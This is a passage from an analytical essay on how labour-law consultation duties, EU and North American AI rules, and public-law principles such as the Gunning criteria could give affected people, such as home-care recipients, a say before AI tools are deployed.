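The cases differ greatly in speed, though the comparison is rough because they do not all start from the same event.

| Case | Start | First order or award | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS Group | Council asks for consultation, Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | 4 months |
| Gisi | Company announces job cuts, May 2026 | Sept 2026 | 4 months |
| Longmont | Union asks for talks, May 2022 | Sept 2022 (enforced June 2023) | 5 months (13 to enforcement) |
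| MetLife | Council sues, June 2024 | Feb 2025 | 8 months |
| Politico | First grievance, Aug 2024 | Nov 2025 | 15 months |
| Frontier Hotel | Union files a charge, Nov 1990 | Aug 1995 | Almost 5 years |
| George Washington University Hospital | Union files a charge, March 2018 | May 2024 (upheld June 2025) | 6 years (7 to the appeal ruling) |

The French judges were quick because they only had to decide whether the company had plainly failed to consult, not whether anybody had acted in bad faith. Longmont was quick at first for the same reason, since the hospital openly refused to bargain. But the Board cannot enforce its own orders and has to ask a federal appeals court, which added more than eight months. The two slowest cases depended on whether an employer had only pretended to bargain, and deciding that meant going through the record of months or years of talks.

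Even four months is a long time for software that a vendor may update every few weeks. The CS Group council lost little by waiting, but only because the company held back the rollout. If it had gone ahead, employees would have had the new programs for more than two months before the judge ruled.

### Whether strong remedies go too far

Employers object that suspending a tool punishes people who did nothing wrong. Some of the France Télévisions employees who already used MedIAGen presumably missed it. The threat of suspension can also make a company drop a small tool that is useful to staff. If a transcription program saves 500 euros a month, a two-month delay costs only 1,000 euros, but the employer's 80 per cent share of an expert's fee could easily be more than the program saves in several years.

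This is a fair complaint about consulting on trivial tools, but weaker remedies would let the insurer ignore the duty for scoring as well as for transcription. It makes more sense to narrow what triggers the duty, for instance with an agreement that lists which tools need only a notice, and to keep the remedy strong for the rest.

A council could also sue, or threaten to, over the tool to win something unrelated, such as a better canteen subsidy, because a suspension would cost the insurer 110,000 euros. French rules limit this leverage. The council has to show an obvious breach, which the councils that sued over Raiponse and Copilot failed to do. The insurer can also end the threat at any time by opening the consultation, which lasts at most two months unless a judge extends it. German employers have less protection because a council's leverage there lasts until the conciliation board rules.

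The councils won six of the eight French rulings on AI described above, so most of those lawsuits were not frivolous. These rulings are weak evidence about the threats that never reached a judge, and companies do not publish what they conceded to avoid a lawsuit.

Judges can also limit the damage by suspending only part of a project, as the judge at Infopro did by sparing the working groups. If the insurer had consulted its council about the drafting but not told it about the scoring, a judge could order it to switch off the scores while letting staff keep using the tool to draft letters.

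## People affected who have no union or works council

The insurer's claims handlers can ask a judge to stop the scoring because the law gives them a body that can sue. The customers who receive the letters have no such body. If the drafting tool misstates their flood cover, they can only complain individually, after the mistake. Patients, tenants, benefit claimants, pupils and residents are mostly in the same position, as are employees in the many workplaces without a union or works council.

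A second invented case shows what people have when no union or works council represents them. A city's home-care department looks after 4,000 elderly and disabled residents. A nurse visits each resident and decides how many hours of help they get a week. The city now wants an AI tool to set the hours from the nurse's notes.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

If the city is in the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act will require it to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to *Recital 96*, in the Act's preamble, the city must identify who the system is likely to affect, what could go wrong for them, and how it would respond. It must then notify a supervisory authority. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some uses of AI by banks and insurers. The insurer would have to assess a tool that prices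 health cover, but not one that drafts claims letters.

In amendments adopted in June 2023 (reproduced on EUR-Lex), the European Parliament proposed that deployers involve representatives of the people likely to be affected "to best extent possible" and give them six weeks to respond. Small firms could opt out. A deployer that could not produce a detailed plan for limiting the harms it found would have to refrain from using the system. The Parliament also wanted employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using high-risk AI at work.

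The final law contains neither consultation duty. Legislators reduced the clause on workers to the duty to inform in Article 26(7) and moved the clause on everybody else to Recital 96, which says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. The city could therefore complete its assessment without speaking to anyone who receives care.

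Data protection law requires slightly more. Under Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation assessing a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". The city would have to justify not asking them, though it makes the first judgement about whether consultation is appropriate.

The two assessments are now easier to merge. The amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk duties, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets a deployer complete parts of its rights assessment by cross-referring to its data protection assessment. The EU's AI Office must also design a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify the work. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights groups that opposed the whole amendment, accepts that this can avoid duplication.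 But it warns that deployers may declare the data protection paperwork sufficient, when that paperwork tends to concentrate on security and can miss harms that don't involve personal data. For example, the city's tool could fully protect the records of people with a rare condition and still give them too few hours.

The warning is plausible, but merging the two assessments could also help. If the city did ask care recipients for their views for the data protection assessment, it could now use their answers in the rights assessment too. Whether the city has to ask them matters more than whether it completes one assessment or two.

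The postponement to December 2027 also delays the rights assessment. EDRi adds that systems already on the market by then may escape most of the postponed rules unless they are substantially modified, and that public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. It also complains that the Commission prepared the amendment through talks with industry, without a proper public consultation.

### Government AI in the United States and Canada

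American federal agencies have a consultation duty that looks stronger on paper, set out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office. The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place, including testing and an impact assessment. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, which resembles a suspension order that the agency has to impose on itself.

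OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists what agencies must report about each high-impact system in full use, including the steps they have taken to consult end users and the public and incorporate their feedback. Agencies report these steps by ticking all the options that apply. Their answers record how they consulted, but not what anybody told them or what they changed as a result.

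The Biden administration's earlier memorandum told agencies to consult "affected communities". The Federation of American Scientists describes the new one as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices. According to FairNow, which sells AI compliance software, the new memorandum recommends usability testing as a way of gathering feedback. Usability tests show whether people can operate a system, but the nurse operates the home-care tool, and she may find it very convenient while it halves a patient's hours of care.

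Agencies can also avoid these requirements in three ways. They can decide, with written reasons, that a listed use is not high-impact. Their chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out "when possible". Unlike a French employer, an agency must at least publish a summary of each waiver, so outsiders can see that it skipped a required practice.

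Canada's Treasury Board, which manages the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and last amended it in June 2025. Before a department automates a decision about a person, fully or in part, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. The department must state whether it will consult outside groups, such as civil society organisations, but it may answer no.

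A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards, which include consultation, can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A raw score of 55 per cent would fall to about 47, moving the system from level III, where a human must make the final decision, to level II, where the system may decide alone. Consultation supplies only a few of the points, but the department would earn them whether or not it changed the design as a result.

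Both sets of rules are instructions from the centre of government to its own departments. They do not cover the city, and a citizen who was never consulted would struggle to enforce either set in court.

### What developers do

With so little legal pressure, participation depends largely on what organisations choose to do. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared guidance with practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 public bodies, international organisations and civil society groups. Twenty-six of the 29 recommended involving people outside the developing organisation as a way to rebalance decision-making power. They also surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

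The practitioners mostly involved people who mattered to sales. Typical end users took part in 58 per cent of the projects. Of all respondents, 28 per cent expected their system to affect the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public, so at most one in seven of those who expected an effect had done so. For people who do not use a system but are affected by it, such as the home-care patients, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent. Practitioners who expected an effect on a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, although with so few cases the test could have missed a modest difference.

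Involvement also came late. The most common methods, trying out prototypes (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent), took place when the system's purpose was already fixed. None of the ten interviewees had worked out that purpose with users or affected people. One described finding serious risks for a vulnerable group and said management would do "a bit" if bad press threatened the company's numbers.

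Most of the survey's respondents came from a paid online panel, many were men in the United Kingdom, and people already interested in participation were more likely to respond, so the true figures may be lower still. The respondents also build AI rather than deploy it, but any gaps in a developer's consultation carry over to a city that buys the finished tool.

Some evidence suggests that a legal duty would change behaviour. The 28 per cent who gave legal requirements as a reason for involving others ranked it, on average, as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues conclude that regulation could be a strong lever. But it might produce only involvement that can be counted for legal purposes, and the internal group that developers involved most often was their own legal team.

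### Participation-washing

AI developers borrow their consultation methods from participatory design, which *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces to projects in the 1970s in which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions worked out together how computers should change jobs. The paper also reviews recent studies of AI projects, which found that most participation happens after the main design decisions and that most academic projects inform or consult people without sharing control. Many of today's projects use participatory workshops without a union, which gave workers in the earlier projects some bargaining power.

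Critics such as Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), who argue for a "right to AI" in *Position*, use "participation-washing" to mean inviting people to take part without giving them real decision-making power or following through on what they say. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. They argue that participation has to build from information to consent and then to agency, the ability to shape the outcome. They also mention earlier projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which Arnstein would have placed on the bottom two rungs of her ladder of participation.

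In the definition of participation-washing by Mushkani and colleagues, follow-through is a better test than decision-making power. If a lack of decision-making power is enough, then every consultation is participation-washing, including Arnstein's meeting in Denver, where residents without a veto got the programme replaced. Outsiders can check follow-through if the city publishes what care recipients told it and what it did in response.

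Real involvement can be useful. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study in which parents who took part in work on child-welfare algorithms helped the researchers better understand where the algorithms might fail. Voluntary tools also exist, such as the toolkit in Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, which prompts developers to justify using AI at all and explains how to involve marginalised groups at each stage. But the same paper reports that practitioners seldom use such toolkits, partly because academics design them without industry. Voluntary advice therefore mainly reaches people who already intended to consult those affected.

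### The Gunning principles

English public law has the most developed test of consultation outside employment. It comes from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute over school closures and mergers in London. The judge adopted four requirements:

- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
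- It must allow adequate time.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account before deciding.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed the Gunning criteria for fair consultation in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). In 2012 the central government had replaced a national benefit that helped poor households pay council tax with local schemes, and gave councils about a tenth less money to fund them. Haringey asked residents how it should design a less generous scheme, but did not tell them that it could instead have raised the tax, cut other services or drawn on its reserves. The justices ruled the consultation unlawful because people needed to know, at least briefly, which realistic alternatives the council had rejected and why. The duty is likely to be more demanding when an authority plans to take away a benefit people already have.

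Care recipients could use this too. A city would repeat Haringey's mistake if it asked them only how the tool should explain its decisions and didn't mention that it could keep the nurses' judgement or hire more nurses.

The first two requirements can conflict when the proposal is an algorithm. In April 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual asked for views on how to grade pupils whose exams the pandemic had cancelled, and received more than 12,000 responses in two weeks. Because the statistical model was still at a formative stage, nobody could say how it would treat a particular pupil. On results day in August the model lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government dropped it four days later. The French rule that an employer must consult again at each stage of a complex project fits this problem better. The city should ask about the idea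 first, and ask again when it has test results.

The principles control how a public authority consults, but there is no general duty to consult. That duty comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice, so a city that quietly buys a tool may owe its residents no consultation. The principles also do not normally bind a private company such as the insurer.

The remedy is weaker than the French one. In Moseley's case the Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful but did not order a new one, since the scheme had been running for well over a year. Since 2015, English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. A French judge who suspends an AI tool does not ask whether the works council's opinion would have changed anything. An English authority can try to win by showing that it had firmly made up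 its mind, but this risks admitting that the proposal was never at a formative stage.

### Algorithms in court

Courts have applied similar reasoning to software at least twice. *R (Eisai) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008) concerned the body that advises the English health service on which drugs are worth their cost. The institute had relied on a computer model of costs and benefits when it recommended against paying for certain Alzheimer's drugs for patients with mild disease. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, received a version of the model that it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a version Eisai could run with different assumptions, even though this would take time and the model's developers had an interest in confidentiality.

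The ruling supports anyone who wants to test an AI tool rather than just read about it. But Eisai was a pharmaceutical company with its own economists, while home-care patients given a working copy of the city's model would need someone to run it for them.

The American case is almost identical to that of the invented city. In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate home care for disabled and elderly people, a task nurses had previously done by judgement. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, saw her care fall from 56 hours a week to 32. Recipients sued, represented by Legal Aid of Arkansas. State law requires agencies to give public notice of new rules and accept comments, but the state's notice had not made clear that an algorithm would now set the hours.

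In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system, and in May 2018 a judge barred it permanently because the state had not given proper notice. Questioning in related litigation also revealed errors in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy. Recipients and their lawyers might have found these errors during a proper comment period, before anyone lost care. The system ran for at least a year before a court stopped it, and the state later introduced a different assessment system.

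The Arkansas judges could rule from the notice alone, without deciding whether the algorithm was fair or whether officials had listened. As in the French cases on AI tools, a procedural duty with a clear trigger gave people with little money a case they could win.

### What carries over from labour law

The table takes the features that make consultation work for the insurer's employees and asks what the city could offer its care recipients.

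| Feature | For care recipients | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | A letter and a nurse's visit before the city signs a contract | Many are ill, and some cannot read the letter |
| Disclosure | Error rates by medical condition, and the alternatives | Nobody to analyse them |
| Reasoned reply | A published list of objections with the city's answers | Nobody returns to check the answers |
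| Suspension | A court or regulator stops the tool | Somebody has to ask in time |
| Standing representative | None | Recipients do not know each other |
| Repeated dealings | None as a group | Each person meets the city alone |
| Paid time | None | Taking part costs money and effort |
| Legal standing | Individuals can often sue | Cost, and short deadlines |
| Power to strike | None | They need the care |

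The first four rules govern what the decision-maker does, and a legislator could copy them almost word for word. The insurer's disclosure list needs only small changes, such as replacing "type of claim" with "medical condition". But each rule depends on someone on the other side reading the documents, spotting any gap and complaining before the deadline. Labour law provides for such a person and for her time to be paid.

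An easily overlooked advantage of a works council is that managers have to deal with it repeatedly. If the insurer's managers break a promise about scoring, they will face the same council next month over holiday rosters and need its cooperation. The city's officials will never negotiate with most care recipients again, so they lose little by breaking a promise to them.

A Canadian case shows how much a standing representative helps. The Canadian constitution obliges the government to consult Indigenous peoples about projects that may affect their rights, and First Nations have governments of their own to speak for them. In *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval of an oil pipeline expansion, partly because officials had mostly listened, taken notes and passed the concerns on. That is nearly the same kind of empty ritual that can occur with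 AI, and the court could prove it from years of correspondence with organised parties. The government consulted again, gave its representatives more authority, and approved the project with changes in 2019. The courts let that approval stand.

Unions and other organised groups can also go to court on behalf of people who have no union, such as benefit claimants. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a government system that searched combined personal data for signs of welfare fraud, because it was too opaque to protect people's privacy. The plaintiffs included privacy groups and the trade union federation FNV. The court did not rule on consultation.

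For people without a union, the power to withdraw their work or cooperation is the hardest to replace. Ajmani and colleagues describe how Reddit's volunteer moderators made more than 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's data dealings with AI firms. Reddit kept its new charges for data access even though it needed the moderators' work, and care recipients have nothing comparable to withhold. Employees have some legal protection even without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the US Supreme Court protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. An American private-sector employer generally may not dismiss staff for jointly refusing to work over an AI tool, though it has no duty to bargain with them.

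### Substitutes

A public fund can pay for representation. California's utilities regulator has run such a scheme since the 1980s. Consumer groups that take part in its cases over electricity or gas prices can claim their costs, including experts, if they made a substantial contribution to the decision. The utility pays and recovers the money from customers. The rule also usefully requires the regulator to identify what the group said that affected the decision, which is close to the follow-through test. But the regulator itself judges how open it was to what groups said, and groups are paid only after the decision, so they need savings or lawyers willing to wait for payment. Care recipients would need payment in advance, which makes it harder to avoid funding groups that contribute nothing.

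A standing panel gives affected people both a representative and repeated dealings with the organisation deploying AI. Mushkani and colleagues propose local AI councils along these lines. Oakland, California, has had a Privacy Advisory Commission since 2016, and city departments must bring it their plans for surveillance technology before they buy any. The elected city council makes the decision, and in 2019 it banned the city's use of facial recognition with the commission's support. This is good evidence that an advisory body can influence policy, but weaker evidence that other cities could copy the model, because Oakland set up its commission after residents had campaigned against a planned surveillance centre. Where nobody is campaigning, a panel that the city appoints may turn into the friendly committee that Arnstein called placation.

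A regulator can act where there is no works council to sue. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and age checks. No court in the French cases moved as fast. However, the authority acted on its own view of the law, without needing users to take part. Regulators also choose their cases, and one city's home-care tool may never be a priority. EDRi criticises the 2026 amendment for making equality and other rights bodies obtain documents through the market supervision authorities, which adds a step before anyone can act.

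A regulator works best when someone alerts it to problems. For the city, the most promising combination is a paid panel of care recipients and relatives that receives the test results and can refer disputes to an authority with the power to suspend the tool. No one has tested this combination, and each example above includes only one part of it.

### Who turns up, and who waits

A demanding procedure may help the wrong people, because those who answer public consultations usually have time, confidence and something to protect. Einstein, Glick and Palmer (2019) studied the minutes of planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Older residents and homeowners were overrepresented among the speakers, and only about 15 per cent of comments supported the proposed housing. The people who would have moved into it were mostly absent. If the city holds an evening meeting about home care,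 it will probably hear from articulate relatives of current recipients but not from anyone still waiting for help.

Delay also harms people who are absent from the consultation. Suppose 200 residents a month apply for home care, and an AI tool would cut the wait for a decision from ten weeks to four. A two-month consultation makes 400 applicants wait six extra weeks each, or 2,400 weeks without care. Suppose also that the tool would give 5 per cent of the 4,000 current recipients too few hours of care, and that nobody would notice for six months, which adds up to 5,200 weeks with too little care. On these figures, the consultation does more good than harm only if its chance of catching the error is above about 46 per cent. The threshold should be higher, because a week without any care is worse than a week with too little.

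This objection defeats any rule that would stop every tool until everyone has spoken. It is weaker against a procedure that treats new applicants and current recipients separately. The city could let the tool propose provisional hours for new applicants, with a nurse free to overrule it, and wait to use it on current recipients until the consultation ends. Nobody would then wait longer for care or lose hours they already have. The city can also consult while it is still comparing products, when the talks add no delay.

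To avoid hearing only from people who volunteer, the city could choose 60 people by lot, 40 from current recipients and 20 from the waiting list, pay them, and send the nurse to those who cannot travel. Some would refuse, and 60 people could easily miss a problem that affects one patient in a thousand, so the city would still need to test the tool on its own records. But a lottery gives everyone on the waiting list the same chance of an invitation, including people who have never been to a meeting.
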